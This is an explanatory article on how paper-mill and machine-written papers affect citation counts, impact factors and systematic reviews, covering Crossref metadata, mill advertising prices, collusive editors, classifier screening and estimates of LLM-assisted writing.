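# What Paper-Mill and AI-Generated Papers Do to Citation Counts, Knowledge Graphs and Altmetrics

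## What citation indicators count, and how a paper comes to be counted

A citation indicator is a number computed from counts of citations, such as the h-index of a researcher or the impact factor of a journal. Universities consult these numbers when they hire and promote, ranking organisations build league tables from them, and librarians use them to choose journals. Two other products draw on overlapping records. A scholarly knowledge graph is a database that links papers, authors, journals or scientific claims to one another, and altmetrics are counts of the online attention a paper gets, such as posts, news mentions, saves and downloads. Software does the counting in every case, and nobody reads the underlying papers in full. One citation therefore adds one to the total whether it comes from a careful clinical trial or from the product of a paper mill, a business that produces manuscripts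 or sells authorship on them to researchers who did not do the work. (Prestige-weighted counts, which give more weight to citations from influential sources, are an exception.)

### The common indicators

When paper A lists paper B in its bibliography, the entry is a reference in A and a citation to B. The usual count for B rises by one, however often A discusses B in its text. Clarivate, which owns the Web of Science database, gives the reasoning behind such counts in its *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026), which describes each reference to a scholarly publication as "an acknowledgement of influence".

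In 2005 the physicist Hirsch, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, proposed a single number for comparing researchers who compete for jobs, promotion and grants. Rank a researcher's papers from most to least cited, and write c(k) for the number of citations to the paper in position k. Then:

h-index = the largest k for which c(k) ≥ k

A researcher whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least 4 citations each, but not all five have at least 5. Hirsch preferred this number to total citations because a few highly cited papers, perhaps with many co-authors, can inflate a total. In the example, a hundred more citations to the top paper would raise the total from 30 to 130 but leave h at 4. Just three more citations, one to the fourth paper and two to the fifth, would raise h to 5. Hirsch remarked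 that scientists intent on raising their h-index by citing themselves would target the papers just below the threshold.

Hirsch also offered benchmarks from physics, "with large error bars", of an h of about 10 to 12 for tenure at a major research university and about 18 for a full professorship. The highest h Hirsch found was 110 in physics and 191 in the life sciences, so the same number means different things in different fields. Hirsch warned that a single number only roughly approximates a researcher's record, and that evaluators should remember this especially in tenure decisions.

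A simpler relative of the h-index came from Google Scholar (2011), Google's academic search engine, when it introduced author profiles:

i10-index = the number of an author's articles with at least ten citations

The researcher in the example has an i10-index of 1.

The journal impact factor applies to journals and covers a short window. For 2025, Clarivate computes it as follows:

impact factor = citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of articles and reviews the journal published in 2023 and 2024

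The numerator and denominator of the impact factor cover different items. Citations to editorials and letters count in the numerator, but the editorials and letters themselves are not counted in the denominator. Since its 2025 release, Clarivate has also excluded citations to and from retracted papers, meaning papers for which the publisher has issued a notice that readers should no longer rely on them. The retracted papers themselves still count in the denominator. Excluding a few citations can change a small journal's impact factor substantially while leaving a large journal's published figure the same. In Clarivate's example, a small journal with 10 citable items and 10 citations falls from 1.0 to 0.8 because two of the citations involve retracted papers. A large journal with 1,015 citable items loses 4 of its 4,810 citations and stays at 4.7.

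Field-weighted citation impact, an indicator in Elsevier's Scopus database, corrects for differences between fields:

field-weighted citation impact = citations to the paper ÷ average citations to papers of the same field, year and type

A value of 1 is average. A paper with 12 citations in a field where comparable papers average 4 scores 3. But the average depends on what else is in the database. Suppose 100 comparable papers have 400 citations in total, and 50 paper-mill articles then join the group. Nobody cites the new articles, and they cite only work outside the field. The average drops from 4 to about 2.7, and the first paper's score rises from 3 to 4.5 without any new citations. Clarivate's Journal Citation Indicator is a similar measure for journals, and it also adjusts for field, age and type of article.

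*Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) lists where users find these numbers. Google Scholar, Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly works) all show an h-index. Only Web of Science shows the impact factor, and only Scopus shows the field-weighted measure. One researcher can have four different h-indices on the same day because each service counts citations from a different set of documents.

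### The route of a reference

An author types a reference into a manuscript, exports it from reference software, or accepts it from a language model. The manuscript goes to a journal, where an editor and usually some outside reviewers decide whether to publish it. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) describes the next steps. Before publication, the publisher registers a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper's web page, with a registration agency. The main agency is Crossref, whose members are publishers and other producers of scholarly material. The publisher also deposits metadata, a structured description of the paper that includes its title, authors, date and, with most publishers, the full reference list.

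A reference can be counted only once it is linked to the record of the cited work. The publisher may supply the cited work's DOI, or Crossref's software may match the text of the reference to a record. OpenAlex and Dimensions, a database from the company Digital Science, then collect the deposited metadata, combine it with other sources and compute the citation counts that a university's dashboard displays. According to Crossref's *Good infrastructure is patient work* (2026), members register around 37,000 records a day, and outside tools query the metadata more than two billion times a month.

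The journal's editor and reviewers are the last people on this route whose job includes judging the paper's quality. According to Crossref's *Metadata principles and practices*, its members supply the metadata, and "we don't curate or clean up the metadata in any way". Crossref adds some metadata, such as the DOIs it has matched to references, and flags these additions as its own. It also runs checks and reports problems to members, who remain responsible for correcting them. The accuracy of a record therefore depends on the publisher that deposited it. Besançon and colleagues found journals whose deposits contained sneaked references, which appear in a paper's metadata but not in the paper.

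Honest mistakes also get through. Crossref's *The myth of perfect metadata matching* explains that no matching method can always be right because people write references for other people, who can work out a missing volume number or a garbled title from context, while software has to match the same messy string to one correct record. Errors in the metadata that publishers deposit make matching harder. Crossref's *Flies in your metadata ointment* describes how a genuine citation may never link to an article if the publisher wrongly registered the article as starting on page 1, the pagination error Crossref's support team sees most often.

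According to Crossref (2026), a DOI confirms that somebody published an item and identifies who is responsible for it. It is not a sign of quality, though many readers take it for one. Crossref keeps the barriers to membership low on purpose, arguing that new publishers would have less chance of developing good practices if only proven ones could join. That is a fair reason, but the policy leaves users of the data to judge quality, and a dashboard that only adds up the links makes no such judgement.

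The policy is changing slightly. Draft rules that Crossref released for consultation in August 2026, and planned to make final in December, would forbid members to operate as a paper mill, sell authorship or references, or deposit references that are not in the article's reference list. A member with a pattern of fraud would lose its membership. Crossref would still not assess the quality of what its members publish or take up individual cases.

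### Open crawling and journal selection

Google Scholar gathers papers differently, using automated crawlers that, like those of Google's web search, take in documents on mainly technical criteria (Haider, Söderström and colleagues, 2024, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*). Anyone can upload a paper for the crawlers to find, with or without a scientific affiliation. Much of what they collect comes from established journals, but they also collect student papers, working papers and articles from paper mills, and the search page has no filter for peer review. A database of this kind is an open-crawl index. Its great advantage is that it picks up books, theses and regional journals that other databases miss.

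Any checking happens at the sites where authors post their papers. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested four of these sites with a fictional researcher and articles written by ChatGPT. The preprint server arXiv required an email address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from an existing user, so the fictional researcher could not post there. Authorea and OSF verified nothing at sign-up. They moderated the manuscripts and accepted them after two days, though Authorea deleted the account and its articles two weeks after they became public. ResearchGate asked for proof of research activity but did not verify it, and posted the articles immediately.

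Scopus and Web of Science are selective indexes that admit journals after a review. An independent board selects the journals for Scopus, and Clarivate applies its own quality criteria for Web of Science. The 2026 edition of Clarivate's journal metrics covers 22,643 journals (Clarivate, 2026). Since 2023, every journal that meets the criteria for the Web of Science core collection has received an impact factor, which Clarivate now describes as a marker of trustworthiness as well as impact. However, these reviews are of journals rather than individual articles, and a journal that passes may go on to publish thousands of articles.

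Selection makes a large difference to citation totals. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, for a few researchers with ordinary citation records, Scopus showed on average 43% fewer citations than Google Scholar in each researcher's peak year. Much of that gap may come from legitimate work that Scopus does not cover. Selection also does not keep out every suspect paper. Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for two stock phrases that chatbots produce, and found 139 papers with signs of undeclared machine writing. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the recognised indexes, but 19 were in journals listed by Scopus, Web of Science or one of two other registers. The search could find only papers whose authors had failed to remove the phrases, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

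The choice of index matters partly because many evaluators use the open one, Google Scholar. In May 2023, Ibrahim and colleagues emailed over 30,000 faculty members at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities to ask how they judge candidates for recruitment and promotion. Most of those who replied said they consider citations. Of these, over 60% took the numbers mainly from Google Scholar, more than from all other sources combined, and 73% of respondents said their colleagues use it. Respondents in the computational and social sciences relied on it more than those in the natural sciences, but the survey found no evidence that disciplines differ in whether they consider citations.

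Only 574 people answered, under 2% of those invited, and those with strong views about metrics may have been more likely to reply. Ten elite universities are also a poor guide to institutions with different promotion rules. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. Google Scholar's lead over the alternatives is wide enough to be believable, at least for universities of this kind. The study, which Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, is still useful evidence that people use the index with the fewest safeguards to make real decisions.

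### What a count takes for granted

A citation count can be perfectly correct as arithmetic and still measure nothing of interest. Anyone who reads it as a measure of influence assumes four things about each citation in it:

1. The citing paper exists, and a competent reviewer or editor vetted it. Paper-mill articles that slip past a journal's review break this assumption, and so do invented studies that go straight onto an open repository.
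2. The citing author chose the reference for its content. This fails in a citation ring, a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their counts, and in the papers of a citation mill, a service that plants references to paying clients.
3. The cited work exists. A fabricated reference describes a work that nobody wrote, often with a plausible title and the names of real researchers.
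4. The record in the database matches the paper. Sneaked references and failed matches both break this one.

A single paper can fail on several counts, as when a mill sells authorship of an article and also sells places in its bibliography.

Some of these assumptions are easier for an outsider to test than others. Software can check whether a cited work exists and whether a deposited reference list matches the one in the paper, although both checks produce errors. Motive is much harder to test. Every scientist builds on their own earlier work and that of their collaborators, and Ibrahim and colleagues concede that it is virtually impossible to be certain whether an author cites out of necessity or to game the system. Even a citation that passes every test may be a weak sign of influence, because authors also cite papers to criticise them or out of habit.

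### Paper mills, machine-written text, predatory journals and preprints

People discussing bad papers often confuse paper mills, machine-generated papers, predatory journals and preprints. A paper mill is a business that produces manuscripts or sells places on their author lists. A machine-generated paper is written mostly by a language model and may or may not report real research. A predatory journal charges authors fees and claims to provide proper peer review but provides little or none. A preprint is a paper that its authors post before peer review, normally with a label saying it has not been reviewed.

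The categories overlap. A mill can hire human ghostwriters and place the result in a respected journal, and an inexperienced researcher can send a sound study to a predatory journal. A preprint server, unlike a predatory journal, is open about whether it reviews papers. Crossref's draft rules likewise allow a member to publish without peer review if its website makes that clear, but not to claim a review that never took place.

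A good study is the hardest case for any rule about machine-written text. Suppose a hospital team measures blood pressure in 200 patients, analyses the data properly, and has a language model turn its notes into an English article. The team checks every sentence and reference and declares what it did, and two competent reviewers recommend publication. The article is machine-generated by the definition above, but it is also a vetted report of real research, and a citation to it is as good a sign of influence as any other. If the team had let the model supply the bibliography and skipped the checking, some references might describe works that do not exist. Those references would make citation counts less accurate, but the measurements would be just as sound.

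Publishing rules are moving toward disclosure. Crossref's draft repeats the Committee on Publication Ethics' guidance to journals that an AI cannot be an author, and an upcoming version of the metadata format may let publishers record that authors used one. Haider and colleagues accept that language models have many legitimate uses in research and academic writing, but are concerned about undeclared use beyond proofreading, which they found in about 62% of the papers they retrieved. The rest contained the same stock phrases, and a detector that looked only for machine-written text would have flagged them all.

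## How much of the literature is paper-mill or machine-written

Paper mills conceal which published articles are theirs, but many advertise openly, so researchers know more about their prices than about their output. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collects 18,710 advertisements that seven businesses posted on their own websites or on Telegram between 2020 and 2026. The businesses appear to operate from India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and most serve academics in their own country or region.

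### How a paper mill makes money

The main product is a place in an article's author list. A typical advertisement lists the article's topic, the positions still open and their prices. On the Latvian company's website, each topic has up to eight positions, and clicking "BUY" opens a form asking for contact details. Across all seven businesses, the median price was $788 for first author, $676 for second, $570 for third, $560 for fourth and $420 for fifth. A mill that sold all five places at those prices would take in about $3,000 for one article. Prices ranged from $36 for the cheapest fifth place to $5,631 for the most expensive first place, probably because customers' incomes differ from country to country.

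Indexing is the main selling point. More than 12,000 of the advertisements mention Scopus and more than 5,000 mention Web of Science. Four of the businesses never name the journal but often state its index and rank, such as "Scopus Q1" (the top quarter of journals in a field). Many customers work for institutions that give credit only for articles in indexed journals, so they care more about whether a journal is indexed than about its subject. Mills also tend to cite their own earlier products. The Indian business also sells textbook authorships, patents and design registrations.

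The dataset cannot show how many of these articles were published. Richardson and colleagues chose channels that were easy to collect and did not match advertisements to publications. Matching is hard because mills change the text after a sale and often publish in a different journal from the one they advertised. After the Russian business noticed that researchers were watching its site, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles taken from real articles.

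To guarantee publication, a mill needs help inside journals. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, looked for such help at PLOS ONE, a large journal that names each article's handling editor. They flagged 45 editors who had accepted later-retracted or publicly criticised papers far more often than chance would predict, or whose own submissions went unusually often to such editors. These 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of the articles it later retracted. More than half had also written articles that PLOS ONE retracted. The pattern strongly suggests cooperation, but it could reflect either a commercial mill or colleagues doing one another favours.

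The same study tracked a broker called ARDA, which lists journals where it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. After Scopus dropped several of them in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed those journals from its site and added others. Scopus later dropped a third of the 39 Scopus journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals active that year. Some of the journals had begun publishing articles outside their subject, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care. Expelling a journal evidently works as a penalty, since the broker abandons it, but by then its articles have already counted.

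### Counting suspect papers

Retractions are the easiest thing to count. In June 2025, the non-profit Retraction Watch database held 64,457 records and listed 5,657 of the retracted papers in PubMed, the main biomedical index, as paper-mill products. Such totals depend on publishers' willingness to investigate. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley alone retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers over a two-year period. A retraction count is therefore a minimum, and a sudden rise may only mean that one publisher has started investigating.

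Other methods rely on traces of mass production. Tortured phrases are awkward rewordings of standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which suggest that someone ran copied text through paraphrasing software. Image reuse is stronger evidence. If two articles about different experiments contain the same picture of cells, at least one of the experiments did not happen as described. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 articles that shared images and found that they formed clusters, with most articles in a cluster published in the same few years by the same few publishers. This is what one would expect if mills produce papers in batches from a common stock of pictures. Journals had retracted only 34% of the articles.

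Richardson and colleagues combined several such lists into a set of 32,786 suspected mill papers. The number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all papers doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected mill papers would increase a hundredfold over a decade, and all papers by about 60%. However, the lists contain only papers that somebody examined, so an increase in checking would look much the same as an increase in fraud. The researchers accept that this could produce false trends.

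A comparison of neighbouring fields suggests that scrutiny alone does not explain retraction rates. Journals corrected roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of papers in each of six areas of RNA biology and gene editing, which suggests that readers checked these areas about equally. But retraction rates peaked at around 4% for long non-coding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer, and stayed near 0.1% for CRISPR gene editing. Paper mills seem to prefer some subjects, so an average for all of science is a poor guide to the risk in a particular field. The growth rate is also less certain than the large differences between fields.

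### A screen for cancer papers and its errors

A text classifier can screen papers that no human investigator has examined. For *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, published in the BMJ, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and the same number of presumably genuine ones. They used most of these to train and tune BERT, a language model suited to sorting text, and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on a separate set of 3,094 papers that image specialists suspected of coming from mills, with 3,100 controls. The model flagged 261,245 (9.87%) of 2.6 million cancer research papers from 1999 to 2024.

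This is not yet an estimate of how many papers came from mills, because the classifier misses some mill papers and flags some genuine ones. Its sensitivity is the share of mill papers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves alone. The flagged papers are a mixture of correct hits and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

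Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists use for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a screen for paper-mill papers has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 10% of papers. The true share is then (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. In a thousand papers, about 59 would come from mills, and the screen would flag 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 941 genuine papers, so almost half of its flags would be wrong.

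The BMJ study reports error rates from two tests. In the first, the model caught 239 of 276 mill papers and wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls. In the second, it caught 2,698 of 3,094 mill papers and wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100 controls. The table shows the correction with both sets of error rates and with two lower specificities chosen for illustration.

| Error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
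|---|---|---|---|
| First test (retracted papers) | 0.866 | 0.956 | 6.7% |
| Second test (specialists' list) | 0.872 | 0.991 | 10.4% |
| Illustration | 0.866 | 0.92 | 2.4% |
| Illustration | 0.866 | 0.90 | below zero |

A difference of less than four percentage points in specificity moves the estimate from about 177,000 papers to about 276,000. At a specificity of 0.90, false positives could account for every flagged paper. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often the model flags ordinary genuine papers, and the tests provide little evidence about that. The controls came mostly from four prestigious journals, such as *Cell*, and from Nordic institutions, with highly cited Taiwanese papers added to the training set. A routine study from a provincial hospital, written in formulaic English, may look more like a paper-mill product than any of these papers do.

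Scancar and colleagues argue that the model does not simply flag Chinese writing, because 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China. This supports their claim, but the controls contained few ordinary Chinese papers, so they offer little evidence of how often the model flags such papers by mistake.

Papers from the early 2000s, before the first reports of paper mills, provide a better check. The model flagged only about 1% of them. If nearly all of those papers were genuine, its false-alarm rate on them cannot have been much above 1%, which fits the second test better than the first. That rate may not hold for later papers, because topics and writing styles have changed and more papers now come from countries that the controls barely represent. A figure of 7% to 10% for cancer research over the whole period is plausible, but the true share could be well below that if the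 screen often flags routine work as fraud. Scancar and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole.

The model flagged more than 15% of each year's papers by the early 2020s, and the share fell slightly after 2022. The drop may have occurred because publishers stopped more mill papers, mills used AI to switch to new templates, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the model flagged more than 10% of cancer papers in 2022, so a high impact factor gives limited protection. By country, the flagged share was 36% for China, 20% for Iran and 2% for the United States. A flag shows that a paper resembles known mill papers, but doesn't prove that a mill produced it. Scancar and colleagues calculate that even if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of the flags would be false alarms. Three journals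 now use the model to screen new submissions, but people make the decisions.

### Formulaic papers from public health data

Some suspect papers use real data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large US health survey whose data are free to download. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, describe large numbers of papers that relate a single predictor in the survey to a single disease, even where many factors act together. An author can start another paper by changing only the predictor or the disease, and AI tools make the analysis and writing quick.

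Many such papers also omit a correction for false discoveries. If a researcher tests 100 predictors that are unrelated to a disease, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about five will look significant by luck. Each can become an article, and someone who reads only that article can't know about the other 99 tests.

*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES articles that covered the same pairing of exposure and outcome as at least one other article. There were 12 of them in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. Three pairings had six papers each. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but we can't tell from the counts who used one, or whether a mill or an ambitious student wrote a given paper. Repeating an analysis can also be useful when the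 second team sets out to check the first team's work.

The *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raise similar concerns about papers that draw on UK Biobank, a British store of genetic and health data, and about articles that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study. The GRADE Working Group (2026), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, advises people who compile systematic reviews to treat formulaic titles, missing pre-registration, implausibly large effects and uncorrected multiple tests as warning signs. Checks for fake images or nonexistent references would miss most of these papers, because the fault lies in the choice of question and the statistics.

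### Estimates of machine-written text

In 2024, Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for stock chatbot phrases and found 139 papers, an early systematic sample of undeclared ChatGPT use. More than half dealt with health, the environment or computing, where a bogus study could influence policy. The team found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses and the 27 environmental papers at 56, so a retraction by the original publisher would leave many copies untouched.

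Deleting one sentence defeats this kind of search, so later researchers looked for changes in vocabulary across millions of papers, which reveal language-model use that can't be seen in any single paper. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, used the full-text search in Dimensions. The share of papers containing "additionally" never grew by more than 9% in a year between 2016 and 2022, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Gray projected the earlier trends forward for groups of such words and counted the surplus. In 2024, about 730,000 more papers than expected, or 12% of that year's output, contained at least two of eight marker words. The names of three colours, used as a control, showed almost no surplus.

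A surplus of this kind is a minimum, and *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) shows how far it can fall short. Its method is in effect the screening correction again, with the presence of a word as the test. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-written papers that would contain the word anyway, which they estimate by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. The sensitivity is the share of machine-assisted papers that contain the word. This share can't be observed, so they set it to 1, its maximum, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

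The word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts from December 2025, against an expected 33%. The difference is 17 percentage points, but the corrected minimum share of machine-assisted abstracts is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, because at most two-thirds of abstracts could have gained the word. Holzwarth and colleagues then used large groups of marker words, so that almost every machine-assisted paper should contain at least one and the minimum should be close to the true figure. In 1.2 million open-access papers, they found signs of machine assistance in 52% of those from 2024, 77% from 2025 and 89% from December 2025.

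The gap between Gray's 12% and their 52% for the same year thus comes mostly from the difference in method, though Gray also covered all fields and they covered only biomedicine. The higher figures fit surveys better. In a mid-2025 Wiley survey, over 70% of researchers said they used language models for help with writing. The main weakness is the assumption that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. People may pick up chatbot words from their reading, or avoid them on purpose. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that some marker words became less common between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising, so any fixed list will go out of date. Even so, only a very large error in the trend would bring the estimate for late 2025 below half.

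The best recent comparison for computer science covers the preprint server arXiv. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in that field, citing the number that language models had produced. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning with two detectors. The first, which estimates a share for a whole group of papers, attributed 13.1% of review papers from 2020 to 2022 to language models. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that period, so they treated the figure as a false-alarm rate and applied the screening correction. The corrected shares for 2025 were 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of other papers. The second detector, the commercial product Pangram, flagged none of the older papers and gave higher shares for 2025, at 43.3% of review papers and 23.3% of other papers.

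Review papers had a higher rate of machine-written text, as arXiv had suspected. But other kinds of papers were so much more common that they accounted for about 26,800 machine-written papers in 2025 by Pangram's estimate, compared with about 4,800 reviews. A ban on reviews therefore leaves most of the machine-written text in place, although moderators may have other reasons to find reviews burdensome. These figures are based on abstracts. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them. Many authors apparently let a model write the abstract and wrote much of the rest themselves.

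### AI assistance and the quality of research

None of these percentages measures how much research is worthless. Word counts cannot distinguish a chemist who used a chatbot to correct grammar from a mill that used one to invent an experiment. The distribution of marker words suggests that much of the use is for help with language. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and in 37% of papers from English-speaking countries. In passages of equal length from December 2025, the rate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Translation and polishing would produce this pattern, but so would some careless uses. Language models also invent references.

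*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of how language models affect scientific output and quality. It analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social science server SSRN. It dated each author's adoption of language models from the first abstract its detector flagged, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest, at up to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably gain most from help with English.

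The comparison does not prove that the models caused the increase. Adoption was not random, and an author entering a productive period submits more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity and that the detector misses authors who edit heavily. The association held when they changed the detection method and the threshold, so some real effect is likely, but its size is uncertain. The preprints also predate much more capable models.

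More papers mean more citations even if nobody cheats. An author who goes from four papers a year to six, with 40 references in each, makes 80 more citations a year. These citations may go to slightly different works, since authors who adopted language models cited more books, and the papers they cited were on average about four months newer and slightly less cited.

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex prose still indicates good research. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of machine assistance, but a lower chance among machine-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

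Publication by mid-2024 is a crude measure, because a good paper from that spring might still have been under review. The reviewers' scores do not have this problem, so they make the finding more convincing. The comparison is between more and less complex papers within each group, so it does not show that machine-assisted papers are generally bad. Elaborate, fluent prose used to take effort and command of the subject, and an editor with 50 manuscripts to sort could treat it as weak evidence of care. It is now less useful as a shortcut. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would work against the researchers who gained most from help with their English.

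## Paper-mill articles in citation counts, before and after retraction

Citation databases treat a published paper-mill article like any other. Later papers can cite it, its reference list adds citations to other people's work, and it adds one to the article counts of its journal and field. These effects change different indicators, and sometimes one effect raises an indicator that another lowers.

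### Citations earned, citations given and extra output

Citations to a mill article count toward the h-index of everyone on its author list, including people who bought their places. Citations from the two calendar years after publication also count toward the journal's impact factor. Candal-Pedreira, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Retracted papers originating from paper mills*, examined 1,182 mill papers that journals had retracted by June 2022. More than nine in ten had at least one citation. The median was 11 citations and the maximum 131, including those made after retraction.

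Nature's *Fake cancer papers get more citations*, a newsletter item from July 2026, reports an analysis of tens of thousands of cancer papers in which suspected paper-mill articles had twice as many citations as genuine ones. The suspected articles often cited one another, which may explain part of the gap. Subject matter may explain some of the rest, since mills prefer certain topics and papers on fashionable topics tend to attract more citations, whoever wrote them.

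The references in a mill article raise the h-index of the authors it cites and, if the cited items appeared in the previous two years, the impact factor of the journals it cites. Whamond, Barnett and Byrne, in *Analysis of Cancer Research Discussion Text and References*, compared 22 retracted mill articles from high-impact cancer journals with 100 other articles. The mill articles had a median of 42 references, slightly fewer than the 47 and 51 in the two comparison groups. However, more of their references first appeared in the discussion section, often in support of background information, and some may have been superfluous. The sample is small, but if 42 is typical, a mill article makes about four times as many citations as it receives. These citations change metrics very little unless many of them go to the same person or journal.

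Extra output affects the impact factor through the denominator. Suppose a journal has n genuine items with an average of f citations each, and it adds m mill articles with an average of a citations each:

impact factor = (n × f + m × a) ÷ (n + m)

Paper-mill articles raise a journal's impact factor only if they average more citations than its genuine items. A journal with 180 genuine items and 540 citations has an impact factor of 3.0. If it adds 20 mill articles with one citation each, its impact factor drops to 560 ÷ 200 = 2.8. If those articles have six citations each, it rises to 660 ÷ 200 = 3.3.

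Mill articles affect field averages in the same way. In the earlier example, 50 uncited mill articles raised a genuine paper's field-weighted citation impact from 3 to 4.5. If those articles had eight citations each, the group average would rise from 4 to 5.3, and the genuine paper's score would fall to 2.25. Honest authors can therefore gain or lose from mill articles in their field, depending on how often those articles are cited.

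### Where the known mill papers appeared

Most research on these effects relies on retracted papers, because those are the ones that somebody has publicly identified. Cheng, Yang and Allen found 10,409 retracted mill papers in the Retraction Watch database up to 2024, with a spike in 2023 (*Scientometrics*, summarised in Price, 2026, *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*). China accounted for 87.8% of them. The most common linked keywords were biomedical in 2011–2016 but came from computing in 2021–2024, and relatively few papers were in the social sciences or humanities. The papers contained more than 97,000 pairs of co-authors. Each co-author can count the same paper in full toward an h-index, so one mill paper can improve several people's records.

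The figure of 10,409 is incomplete even as a count of retracted paper-mill articles. Wiley retracted more articles than that in its mass retractions at Hindawi alone, so the database must list many of them under another reason, such as compromised peer review.

*Identifying common patterns in journals that retracted papers from paper mills* (Mascato Fontaíña, Candal-Pedreira and colleagues, 2025) found that 142 journals retracted 2,051 mill papers between 2020 and 2022. Half of the journals retracted only one, while ten accounted for 62.2% of the total. Most had middling impact factors, with 35.2% in the second quartile of their field and 29.6% in the third. About 20% were in the top quartile and 7% in the bottom. This fits what mills advertise, since their customers need respectably ranked journals and the top ones are presumably harder to get into.

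The distribution is different when papers are counted instead of journals. More than a third of the 2,051 papers appeared in journals without a known quartile, and 494 were in a single conference series, the *Journal of Physics: Conference Series*. That series last had an impact factor in 2005, so those 494 papers could not inflate it, though they could still raise their authors' h-indices. The distribution also depends on which publishers had investigated by the time the study ended. Only two of the papers were from Hindawi, because most of its mass retractions came later. A similar study a year or two later might have found quite different journals.

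### Mill papers in systematic reviews

A systematic review uses a stated method to collect the studies on a question and combine their results. Doctors and officials often rely on these reviews instead of reading the studies themselves. Tang and Cai (2024), in *Citation Contamination of Systematic Review Literature in the Life Sciences*, searched the reference lists of 100,000 systematic reviews, published between 2013 and 2023 and indexed in Web of Science, for 7,887 papers that Retraction Watch had labelled as retracted mill products. They found at least one in 179 reviews (0.179%). These reviews cited mill papers 246 times, including 61 times after retraction.

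In the enlarged version of the study, *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, Tang and Cai (2025) checked 200,000 reviews from 2013 to 2024 against a longer list of 10,409 known mill papers. They found that 512 reviews (about 0.26%) cited a mill paper. After reading those reviews, they found that 299 (0.15% of the full sample) had used a mill paper as evidence, either in a statistical synthesis or to support their results. The share of reviews citing any known mill paper rose from 0.179% to about 0.26%, and the new headline figure of 0.15% is lower only because it uses a stricter definition.

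Both figures are lower bounds on the share of reviews that cite mill papers. The method can find a mill paper only if a publisher has retracted it, Retraction Watch has labelled it correctly and the citing review's record contains its DOI. It works worst for recent reviews, which cite recent papers that publishers have had little time to investigate. The number of reviews that used mill papers as evidence fell from 105 in 2023 to 65 in 2024, but the delay before retraction could explain the fall. The samples consisted of the search results that Web of Science ranked as most relevant, which could have raised or lowered the percentage.

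If the list held only one mill paper in ten, and reviewers used the other nine just as often, the share of reviews with a mill paper in their evidence would be roughly 1.5% instead of 0.15%, because most affected reviews used only one listed paper. The assumption of equal use is a guess. Reviewers may use undetected mill papers more often because they are more convincing, or less often because they are in journals that reviewers ignore.

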